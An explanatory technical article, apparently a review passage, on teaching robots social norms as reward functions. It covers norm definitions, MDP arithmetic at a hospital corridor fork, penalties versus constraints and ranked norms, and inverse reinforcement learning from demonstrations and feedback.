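# Learning social norms as reward functions from demonstrations and evaluative feedback

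## Norms, reward functions and the two kinds of teaching

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a community expect one another to follow, such as lowering your voice in a library or waiting your turn in a queue. Robots are starting to work in hospitals, schools and homes, where norms affect much of what they do, and researchers in human-robot interaction have been looking for ways to teach them. One line of work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward function determines how much reward the agent receives. If a reward function can represent a set of norms, a robot can learn the norms by inferring that function from what people teach it. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) takes this approach, with teachers who both tell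 the learner how to act and judge what it has done.

A designer could also try to program the norms in. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, suspect that a full specification would be too cumbersome, and they regard learning from observation alone as misleading. They would start a robot with norms collected from people and let human teachers refine them. They have doubts about expressing norms in terms of reward, but their account of what a norm is still describes what a reward learner has to learn.

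### What counts as a norm

On that account a norm is an instruction to do, or not to do, some action. It belongs to a particular community and a particular context, and it exists only if enough members of the community demand of each other that they follow it and also do follow it. Malle and colleagues write this as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is a deontic operator (one concerning duty and permission), which marks the action as something to do or avoid. Its subscript f is the force, meaning how strongly people demand this of each other. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community complies. Deontic logic has often treated prescription and prohibition as two separate operators. Malle and colleagues instead adopt a single scale of deontic force, from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for what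 people merely permit, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. Everyday vocabulary has such gradations too. "Frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden", "suggested" is weaker than "required", and in several studies people largely agreed on how strong such terms are.

One example is the hospital norm of staying out of a room while a doctor is examining a patient. The community is the staff, patients and visitors. The context is an examination in progress, the action is entering, the force is close to −1, and prevalence is high if hardly anyone walks in. Once the examination ends, the context changes and people may enter without offence.

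Malle and colleagues use the example of a coffee shop to distinguish norms from related concepts. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand that others do the same, so the habit is only a widespread preference. Getting in line to order is a norm because people both do it and demand it of each other. This demand, or deontic force, also separates norms from goals. A customer may be set on getting a coffee before work, but nobody will reproach her if she gives up and leaves. Values such as loyalty and honesty are ideals that a person can serve through many different actions, whereas a norm specifies an action and the context in which it applies.

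Norms are closely tied to contexts, at least in the data Malle and colleagues gathered. They showed 80 online participants pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. They then took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight contexts. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one context, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A quick free-listing task probably favours whatever is distinctive about a scene, so these figures may overstate how specific norms are to their contexts. One context can also sit inside another. For example, a nursing robot may learn to be quiet in a patient's room and later learn to answer when the patient asks a question. The two norms conflict only until the robot treats "patient's room, question asked" as a separate context.

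The two conditions in the definition, demanding and following, have a close parallel in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to conform to a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and expect others to think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation). Shared behaviour alone is not enough to establish a norm, since most people brush their teeth in the morning whether or not their neighbours do. The same entry describes a case that does not fit easily with Malle and colleagues' second condition, following. Starving hunters among the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, went out alone so that nobody would see their prey and expect a share. The sharing norm affected how they hunted, though an observer would have seen very little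 sharing.

### A hospital robot at a fork

Suppose a delivery robot in that hospital is at a fork in the corridor. The short route takes it into the examination room at step 1 and to its goal at step 3. The detour avoids the room and reaches the goal at step 7. The robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. Entering the room during an examination subtracts c from its reward, which expresses the norm in units of reward.

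The standard model for such a situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For the robot, the states are positions in the building during an examination, the actions are moves, and every move succeeds. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a. (In the norm tuple, s stands for a community instead.) In this example, the reward is 10 on arrival at the goal, −c on entry to the room, and 0 otherwise.

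The discount factor shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The worth of a whole course of action, its return, is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step. The count starts at zero, so the first step carries no discount at all, the third carries γ² and the seventh γ⁶. With γ = 0.9 the two routes come out as

short route: −c + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 − c

detour: 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.31

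The detour is worth less only because it takes longer. Without discounting, both routes would earn 10 before the entry penalty, so any positive c would make the robot take the detour. With γ = 0.9, the short cut is worth about 2.79 more before the penalty, and the norm has to outweigh that difference. An agent with a low discount factor, which gives weight mostly to rewards in the next step or two, is called myopic.

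A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and only then follows the policy. The two are linked by what the field calls a Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

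The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V(s) is the average of the Q-values in state s, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and an asterisk marks its values. At the fork, Q* is 8.1 − c for the short route and 5.31 for the detour.

Subtracting the value of the state from the Q-value gives the advantage,

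Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would get on average from that state. Suppose c is 4. The short route is then worth 4.1, the best available value is 5.31, and under the optimal policy the short route has an advantage of −1.21 while the detour has exactly 0. If the robot currently tosses a coin at the fork, the value of standing there drops to about 4.71, and the advantages become −0.61 and +0.61. So the same correct move can score zero or well above it, depending on which policy one measures it against.

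People do not always pick the best option, and models of them have to allow for slips. The usual device is a softmax, which turns values into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(β·Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. Someone who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and colleagues write the formula with advantages instead of Q-values, which gives the same probabilities because V*(s) is the same for every action and cancels. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At c = 4 and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational walker takes the detour about 77% of the time. At β = 5 the figure is 99.8%, and as β falls towards zero it approaches 50%.

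### Showing, telling and judging

A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions produced when a teacher performs a task. For example, a nurse gives a demonstration by walking from the fork to the goal along the long corridor while the robot watches. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, use performance of the task to distinguish a demonstrator from an adviser, who communicates a message without performing the task.

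One kind of advice is the instruction, as when the robot halts at the fork and the nurse says "go round". Najar and Chetouani call this a contextual instruction because it suggests a single action and makes sense only in the learner's current state. For a learning algorithm, it is in effect a one-step demonstration, a state paired with the right action. In the experiments in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, the teacher names one correct action at a time, despite the word "demonstration" in the title. In practice, though, an instruction can reach the learner in states that a competent teacher would never have entered, while a demonstration covers only the states the demonstrator chooses to pass through.

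Evaluative feedback comes after the learner has acted, or at least proposed to act. For example, the robot enters the examination room and the nurse says "no" or presses a button worth −1. In the studies that Najar and Chetouani survey, teachers gave this feedback by button, voice, gesture or even brain signals. It could be any number between −1 and 1, only −1 or 1, a label such as "correct" or "wrong", or praise with no negative counterpart. Hsiung and colleagues allow any real number. A nurse who says "no, you should have gone round" is giving what Najar and Chetouani call corrective feedback, which implies that the action was wrong and supplies the right one.

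Untrained people proposed both evaluative feedback and demonstration in a study that gave them no teaching interface. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a floor and one pushing a box of medication across a table, at early, middle and late stages of learning. After each video, they asked the viewers how they would help. The answers also included corrective advice, sharing information about the surroundings, and deliberately holding back. The study's definition of demonstration was broad and included describing a route in words. Because the participants only imagined teaching and the tasks were not chosen for their norms, the study shows little beyond the range of signals people think of using.

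Chi and Malle, psychologists at Brown University, provide evidence closer to norms. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), they identify instructing and evaluating as the two main ways people teach other humans, and report that people teaching robots switch between them depending on how well the robot is doing and how much they trust it. Hsiung and colleagues report that in the pair's earlier studies, most participants who trained an agent to behave properly in a medical setting used both. A learner that can take in only one kind of signal would have to ignore part of what these teachers offer.

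The nature of norms is another reason to expect both kinds of teaching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, a norm that someone has adopted is both a rule that guides what they do and a standard by which they assess behaviour. A teacher draws on the rule when showing or naming the right action, and applies the standard when praising or scolding.

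### The cost the learner cannot see

At the fork, the nurse knows how serious it is to walk in on an examination. The robot has the floor plan, the worth of the goal and the discount factor, but it has to infer c from what the nurse does and says. Inferring a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it is called inverse reinforcement learning, because the usual calculation goes from reward to behaviour.

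The main tool is the likelihood, which is the probability that a candidate reward function and a model of the teacher together assign to the observed signal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each signal as a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set of options, so the teacher sometimes picks a worse one. For a demonstration, the options are all the courses of action the teacher could have shown, though nobody lists them. At the fork there are only two. Suppose the nurse takes the detour and β is 1. If c were 0, the short route would be worth 8.1 and the detour 5.31, and a Boltzmann-rational nurse would take the detour only about 5.8% of the time. If c were 4, she would take it about 77% of the time. Her detour is therefore about 13 times as probable under a cost of 4 as under no cost.

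A robot that initially assigned equal probability to the two candidates should now put about 93% on c = 4. This is Bayesian updating, which multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one. With many possible reward functions, the full calculation often becomes intractable, so researchers may instead use the maximum-likelihood estimate, the candidate under which the signals were most probable. If the signals are independent given the reward function, their likelihoods multiply, so three such detours would favour c = 4 over c = 0 by more than 2,300 to one.

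Real sets of norms have more than one unknown. In Hsiung and colleagues' simulated building, a 5-by-10 grid, the learner had to find reward values for five colours of cell, some of which marked prohibited rooms. The reasoning is the same with five numbers as with one, but every step depends on the model of the teacher. For a demonstration, a natural first guess is that the teacher mostly picks the better route. A "−1" for rolling into the room is harder to interpret. The nurse may be reporting the reward for that single step, how much worse the move was than the best alternative, or how it compares with what the robot usually does. Each interpretation gives the same −1 a different likelihood.

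## How a set of norms is written as a reward function

At the fork, the hospital robot had one norm to respect and one cost to learn. A robot in service would need many norms, and Malle and colleagues propose storing them in a cube whose three dimensions are contexts, actions and deontic force. Each filled cell is a norm, which they write as

N = C_i ↦ D_f(A_j)

meaning that in context C_i the action A_j carries force f. If the cells hold the force as a number, a flat table is enough. For the hospital it might begin like this, with invented values:

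| Context | Enter the room | Make noise | Announce yourself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination in progress | −0.9 | −0.6 | – |
| Patient resting | −0.4 | −0.7 | – |
| Delivering medication | 0 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Room empty | 0 | – | – |

A dash means that the context has no norm about the action. Each row is the norm set for one context, a slice of the cube. A robot that recognises the context plans with that row alone. Most cells in a full table would be dashes, since people seem to connect only a limited number of actions with any one context.

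### From forces to rewards

A simple way to turn a row into a reward function is to charge the robot for each violation and subtract the charge from the task reward:

R_C(s, a, s′) = R_task(s, a, s′) − κ · Σ_j |f_Cj| · v_j(s, a, s′)

R_task is the reward for the robot's job, which here is 10 on arrival at the goal. The force of the norm in row C and column j is f_Cj, and v_j is 1 if the step breaks that norm and 0 if it does not. The robot breaks a prohibition by doing the action, and a prescription by not doing the action when it is called for. The factor κ (kappa) converts force into units of reward. With κ = 5, entering during an examination reduces the reward by 4.5, which is the value of c in the fork example, and delivering medication unannounced reduces it by 3.

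A designer could also reward the prescribed action, but then the robot must not be able to earn that reward repeatedly. If every announcement earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a robot that stands at the door announcing itself forever gets a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, more than the 8.1 it would get for delivering by the short route. Penalizing the omission instead avoids this problem.

The rows can be combined in two ways. Malle and colleagues suggest a separate MDP for each row, with more abstract MDPs above them to plan how to move from one context to the next. The alternative is to make the context part of the state, so that one reward function covers the whole table. That function can be a weighted sum of features. A feature is a fact about a step, such as "entered while an examination was in progress", and its weight is the penalty or bonus. The five cell colours in Hsiung and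 colleagues' simulated building are simpler features of this kind.

The choice affects what the robot can plan. In an MDP built only for "examination in progress", the examination never ends, so the robot can only enter or take the detour. With the context in the state, it can also wait. Each step of waiting multiplies the 8.1 by 0.9, and the detour is four steps longer than the short route, so waiting is better if the examination ends within three steps.

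A weighted sum can also share weights between contexts, but whether it should depends on how much norms differ between them. In the free-listing study, 87.5% of prescriptions belonged to a single context, compared with 46% of prohibitions. On average, a prescription appeared in 0.125 other contexts and a prohibition in 1.05, out of a possible seven. The eight scenes included a cave, a beach, a restaurant and a boardroom, which have less in common than two rooms in the same hospital, so norms probably overlap more within a single workplace.

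Malle and colleagues also ran a norm-detection study, in which norms looked less specific to context. They showed 100 people pictures of four contexts, each with 14 candidate actions. Half the actions came from the list people had typed for that context, and half from the lists for other contexts. For each action, participants pressed a key to say whether the norm applied. They accepted 92 to 93% of the context's own prescriptions and about half of those from other contexts. They accepted between 70% and 82% of prohibitions, whether or not these came from the context's own list. The difference between the context's own prohibitions and the others was statistically significant but much smaller than for prescriptions, and people responded more slowly to prohibitions. A sensible reward function might therefore give most prescriptions a separate weight in each context and let many prohibitions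 share one weight across contexts, with corrections for contexts that differ.

### How large a penalty has to be

The table contains forces, but the robot acts on rewards, and the two can come apart. At the fork, c had to exceed 2.79 to make the robot take the detour. A detour that reaches the goal at step n is worth 10 × 0.9^(n−1), so in general the robot stays out of the examination room only if

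c > 8.1 − 10 × 0.9^(n−1)

In a second hospital, with the same staff rules but a longer corridor, the detour might take 15 steps. The detour is then worth only 2.29, and the threshold rises to 5.81. A penalty of 5, which kept the robot out of the room in the first building, now leaves the short route worth 3.1, more than the detour, so the robot enters the room.

The norm is just as strong in the second hospital. The nurses there demand just as firmly that visitors stay out during an examination, and the table would have the same −0.9 in the same cell. The gain from breaking the norm has changed. Other quantities unrelated to the norm also shift the threshold. If the goal is worth 20, both thresholds double. If the discount factor is 0.99, delay barely reduces the goal's value, and the thresholds fall to 0.39 and 1.11.

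So with a finite penalty, the robot breaks the norm whenever the short cut is worth more than the penalty. For some norms that is what people want. Malle and colleagues expect a competent robot to know when it may break a moderate prohibition to follow a strong prescription, as when someone lies to save a life. But a long detour doesn't justify walking in on a patient, so here a designer could set c above 8.1, which makes entering worse than taking the detour, however long it is.

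Raising the penalty c can also stop the robot from cutting through the room when it should. Suppose the robot sometimes carries emergency equipment, the delivery is then worth 20, and staff want it to cut through the room even in the first building. It will do so only if c is below 5.57, but routine deliveries in the second building need c above 5.81, so no single value works for both. The table avoids this conflict by treating "emergency" as a separate context with its own row, which requires the robot to recognise emergencies.

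Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They call a reward function Markov if it depends only on the current step, as R(s, a, s′) does. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable Markov reward function, but no single function suits them all, even when the environments share the same states and actions. The two hospitals without emergencies are an easier case, since any c above 5.81 works in both. When a common reward function exists for a finite set of known environments, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. This doesn't help a designer who doesn't know which building the robot will work in, because the algorithm needs the environments to be specified.

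### Hard cases

Malle and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for each prohibition it respects would accumulate unlimited reward, because even in a corridor it is always avoiding collisions with countless objects. They would instead only penalize violations. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through a case in which rewarding compliance with even one norm causes problems.

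In one example, the agent is a merchant who crosses a map collecting wood and ore. It gets 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and the agent earns a bonus r for every step at which it does not break the norm. With a discount factor of 0.9, r must exceed 103.1 for the agent to get more reward from leaving the tree alone than from taking the wood. But the merchant can also stay in a dangerous area and make 15 futile attempts to escape, collecting the bonus each time, before it loses 50 points. Finishing the journey yields more reward than this only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r satisfies both conditions.

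The problem comes from the logic of conditional norms. "If you are at a tree, do not extract" is true whenever the agent is not at a tree, so the agent is rewarded for complying with a norm that isn't in force. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two of the same researchers, calls the resulting behaviour procrastination. Their remedy is to punish violations only. In the merchant's case, the penalty must still exceed 103.1, by the same calculation, but the upper limit disappears because delaying no longer brings any reward.

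Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, also distinguish obeying a norm from behaving in a way that is irrelevant to it. They group norms into "institutions", such as a store with buyers, sellers and goods, and classify each stretch of behaviour as fulfilling a norm, violating it or neutral. A program then derives rewards from those labels. Because the norms mention only abstract roles, actions and objects, a designer can reuse an institution in a different shop by specifying who the buyer is and what counts as paying. Reusing the institution does not by itself determine how large the rewards should be in each shop.

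A Markov reward function cannot express some norms that depend on the past, because it takes no account of how the agent reached its current state. Abel and colleagues' simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but must stick to it. A rule that a robot must keep to one side of a corridor, left or right, would have the same form if the state recorded only how far along the robot was. Suppose the corridor has two stretches. For left-left and right-right both to be optimal, left and right must be equally good on each stretch. But then left-right, which the norm forbids, is optimal as well.

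Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward function. Random sets are surely less orderly than human norms, so the fractions are weak evidence of how often a real norm would fail. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) revisits a different kind of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward function can rank one above the other, because both earn the same reward from the start state. This could matter for norms about what to do after a mistake. A robot that never enters the examination room will score the same whether or not it would apologise and leave if it did enter, unless some of its training starts inside the room.

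When a norm depends on the past, the usual solution is to add memory to the state. For the corridor, one extra variable that records the chosen side is enough. Reward machines add this memory systematically. They are small finite-state devices that change state when certain events happen, and their current state determines which rewards apply. Neufeld and colleagues' method builds a similar automaton for each norm and combines its states with those of the environment. The drawback is that ten norms with two automaton states each can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

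Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, argue that this answer assumes too much. They simulated a care robot that should give care if and only if the person's latest signal was consent. The person signalled only occasionally, and the state did not include their current preference. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward function and a corresponding policy from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In each of 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70% of time steps.

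Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that adding a variable for consent would have solved the problem. They reply that neither the robot nor its designers know in advance which part of the past a new norm will depend on, and that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm. Storing the entire past would not work either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice. They allow that a learner could work out what to remember together with the reward function. The experiment is therefore evidence against learning rewards over a fixed and incomplete state, which is how a norm learner usually starts, but not against writing the consent norm as a reward once someone has identified the missing variable.

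Another solution is to use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that for any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. The paper gives conditions for when such a reward exists, but no algorithm for checking them.

A reward function of the form R(s, a, s′) can value an action itself as well as its outcome. Malle and colleagues object that an MDP values an action only by the change of state it brings about. Telling a patient something politely or bluntly has the same outcome, "information delivered", yet the norm is to be polite. A norm can also guide a robot that doesn't know what state its action will lead to. This is a good argument against rewards that depend only on outcomes, but the reward notation in their own chapter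 also includes the action, so a designer can penalise blunt delivery directly. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately let their violation conditions refer to actions, because many norms require or forbid an action regardless of what follows. The designer still has to give the robot "politely" and "bluntly" as two separate actions, and the robot still needs predictions to plan the rest of its task.

Saving a kilowatt-hour is worth about the same today as tomorrow, and a robot can measure it, but the value of obeying a norm is often symbolic and may change when people face a new situation. Malle and colleagues conclude that designers should put the two on a common scale by expressing efficiency as one more norm, perhaps a mild prescription with a force of 0.3. The robot would then learn from the community how to balance speed against courtesy.

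Asking the community is a good idea because people can answer questions about force more easily than questions about reward. A nurse can say that courtesy matters more than speed, but she probably wouldn't know what to make of "minus 4.5". Somebody still has to decide how violations add up, just as somebody has to choose κ. If the robot added up force and counted every extra step as a breach of "be efficient", a four-step delay would come to 1.2, more than breaking the strongest possible prohibition once.

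Some norms apply only after another has been broken. In AIhub's driving example, a driver should keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. Philosophers call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation. Giving each rule its own penalty handles this well. If the penalty is 5 for breaking the first rule and 3 for breaking the second, a driver with a tailgater has already incurred the 5 but can still avoid the 3 by slowing down.

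Exceptions that nobody has listed are harder to handle. If a fire alarm goes off during the examination, the robot needs a row for "examination, alarm", and an empty row would permit everything. It seems safer to let a new variant inherit the norms of the broader context until a teacher changes them, and Malle and colleagues expect variants to share many norms. They also note that a robot can go wrong by misidentifying the context, by lacking a norm or by giving a norm the wrong force. Changing a weight repairs the last two faults, but if the robot has misidentified the context, it may spoil a norm that was correct. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a norm's purpose often eludes any rigid interpretation, and a longer list of contexts would not supply it. They see this as a deeper problem that affects both logical and data-driven methods.

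### Constraints and logical rules

A robot may violate a norm despite the penalty, so a designer can instead rule the action out with a hard constraint. The robot then collects as much task reward as it can using only policies that never take that action. One way to enforce the constraint is shielding, in which a separate monitor blocks forbidden actions as they come up. Researchers can also learn constraints from demonstrations. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan have since proposed a format between penalties and hard constraints, which ranks the norms and allows the robot to violate one only for the sake of a higher-ranked norm.

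The fork shows how these formats differ. In the emergency below, the delivery is worth 20 and a norm requires the robot to arrive by step 5. The ranking puts that norm above the ban on entering, and the ban above routine deliveries.

| Situation | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 9 | Hard constraint | Ranked norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, 7-step detour | goes round | goes round | goes round | goes round |
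| Routine delivery, 15-step detour | enters | goes round | goes round | goes round |
| Emergency, 7-step detour | enters | goes round | goes round | enters |
| Routine delivery, no detour | enters | stays put | stays put | stays put |

A penalty of 9 produces the same behaviour as the constraint in all four situations. Both keep the robot out in the emergency, when most people would want it to go in. Only the ranking gives the answer a nurse would probably give in every situation, and it does so because someone supplied the order of the norms.

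Rewards can also express a ranking of norms. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat each norm as a separate objective in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). Instead of tuning the penalties by trial and error, they compute penalties large enough for the ranking to hold in the environment at hand. They prove that, if the norms do not conflict, a policy that is optimal for every norm minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each. Discounting makes later violations count less, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a violation at step 7 counts only 0.53 times as much as one at step 1. Since the agent keeps separate Q-values for each norm, a designer can also suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero.

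In one of their test maps, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas and also reach the market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. The merchant crosses one dangerous area because it would otherwise be stuck at the start. It goes around a second, even though that area offers more resources. A fixed penalty for entering dangerous areas could produce the same route on this map, but the designer would have to find the right penalty, and might have to find another for the next map.

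Logical rules differ even more from reward functions. Kasenberg and colleagues write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic. The hospital norm becomes "always: if an examination is in progress, do not enter". A person can read and correct this rule, and it applies unchanged in both hospitals. The consent norm is also easy to write with "until", since the robot should give care until the person withdraws consent. However, searching for a formula that fits observed behaviour is slow, and Kasenberg and colleagues expect their method to take a long time to find the consent rule.

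A temporal logic formula can describe what counts as a violation, but it cannot express that the act is forbidden, because a formula is only true or false of a course of events, whereas an obligation still holds after someone breaks it. Once violations are possible, the robot also needs a way to compare how bad they are. Kasenberg and colleagues count how many time steps would have to be deleted from the robot's history for the rule to hold, again with a discount. Standing in the examination room for five steps is then a worse violation than passing through in one. This count works much like a penalty, so logic and reward differ less in whether they need numbers than in who can read the rule and how much of the past it takes into account. Neufeld and colleagues use both, with a logical formula to detect violations and a penalty to deter them.

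### Adding norms to a task reward

Most of these examples use small maps. In 2026, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined the penalties with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables of values, and reported that agents learned to comply with challenging norms in a complex environment. People still write the norms by hand in this line of work.

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) took the norms from a trained model instead. The model was a classifier that had learned to distinguish normative from non-normative behaviour using *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. They noted that a plain sum of the classifier's output and the task reward is hard to tune, and tried several ways of combining the two for agents in three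 text-based worlds.

In one world, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the path that involves beating the informant and shooting the robber is shorter than the decent one. An agent with only the task reward favoured the violent path, while agents whose task reward was multiplied by the classifier's score almost always took the decent one. In another world, a post-office clerk stamps forms and can stop to help customers, but loses the reward for a form by doing so. The agents with the multiplied reward almost never helped. The formula used by Al Nahian and colleagues suggests that this is because helping earns no task reward, so multiplying by any score still gives zero. They think the normative reward was too small to make up for the loss, but the formula offers a simpler explanation. An added term, like the penalties in the hospital table, can give value to kindness outside the job,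 whereas a norm term that only scales the task reward can only influence how the agent does its job.

The agent that did help used policy shaping, which does not change the reward but re-ranks the available actions by the classifier's score just before the agent chooses. It reached only about 40% of the highest task score seen in that world. In the superhero world, it took the decent path less consistently than the multiplying agents, partly because the classifier misjudged some descriptions of good actions.

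Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, argue that implicit, context-dependent norms are difficult to encode as explicit reward functions. They recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where one player steers a pedestrian and another a car, and drew three principles from comparing successful encounters with unsuccessful ones: the outcome should become predictable early, one player should claim priority while the other yields, and both should respect who has the advantage. They put these principles into the prompts of language models, and later distilled them into smaller policies that could play in real time. The resulting agent, when playing with people, scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of humans.

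That result strongly supports stating norms explicitly, at least in a two-player crossing game. It is weaker evidence against using rewards, because Yang and colleagues attach a numerical measure to each of the three principles. A designer could, in theory, use those measures as weighted features, just like "entered while an examination was in progress".

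## What demonstrations reveal about norms

Once a designer has described a set of norms with features, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate the features' weights from behaviour, as the robot did when it inferred the entry penalty c from the nurse's detour. Many values of c would explain that detour equally well, and the main forms of IRL differ mostly in how they choose among such candidates. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces these methods alongside a parallel literature in economics.

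### From optimal experts to fallible ones

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, looked for reward functions under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. At the fork, the detour is optimal whenever c is at least 2.79, so penalties of 3, 30 and 3,000 all qualify. Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere also qualifies, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But the margin at the fork is c − 2.79, which grows with c, so the method selects the largest penalty the designer allows.

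In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can imitate an expert without finding the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features and compared feature counts, meaning the discounted total of each feature along a route. The nurse's detour has a goal count of 0.9⁶ = 0.531 and an entry count of 0. A robot with the same counts earns the same reward as the nurse whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to know c. In the second hospital, where the detour is longer, no route has those counts, so the robot needs the weights to choose a route. Matching the nurse's counts in the first building does not determine them.

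Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, does settle on one answer. Many probability distributions over routes have the right average feature counts, and the method picks the most random of them, so as to assume nothing beyond the counts. The probability of a route τ is then

P(τ | w) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Σ exp(w · φ(τ′))

where φ(τ) stands for the feature counts of the route, w for the weights, and the sum runs over every route from the same start. This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to whole routes and with β absorbed into the weights. Recent work such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still sets out the same formula. Ziebart's group tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing. The 2008 version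 favours risky actions when the outcome of a move is uncertain. A 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, corrects this by counting only the randomness in the person's choices.

Matching the counts in this way gives the same weights as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. For demonstrations made of states and actions, the likelihood is

L(w) = Π π_w(a | s)

The product runs over every state-action pair the teacher has shown, and π_w is the softmax policy for the weights w. A full walk contributes one factor per step and an instruction contributes only one, so the same formula covers both.

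Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007 with a Boltzmann-rational expert, uses this likelihood to update a distribution over reward functions. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) keeps the calculation manageable by using a finite sample of candidate reward functions. It also uses a simpler model of the expert, who takes each of the best actions with one fixed probability and each of the others with a lower one. Under that model, all penalties above 2.79 give the nurse's detour the same likelihood.

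### One gradient step

To maximise the likelihood, a learner starts with a guess and moves the weights in the direction that makes the demonstrations more probable. For the maximum entropy model, that direction is

∂ log L / ∂w = demonstrated feature counts − expected feature counts under w

Suppose the robot has seen one detour and starts at c = 0, with β = 1 and a step size of 1. At c = 0 the model predicts that the nurse enters the room 94.2% of the time, so the expected entry count is 0.942. The demonstrated count is 0. The weight on entering is −c, so the penalty rises by the difference:

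c ← 0 + 1 × (0.942 − 0) = 0.942

At the new value the model predicts entry 86% of the time, and the next step takes c to about 1.81.

The expensive part is the expected count. To find it, the algorithm has to work out how a noisy walker with the current weights would behave in every state, which means solving a planning problem inside each gradient step. With β = 1, this inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation:

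Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ · log Σ exp(Q(s′, b))]

The sum runs over the actions b available in the next state. Its logarithm is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value, which allows for the walker's later choices also being imperfect. A second pass follows the resulting policy forward from the start and adds up how often each feature occurs. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly and solves the problem again.

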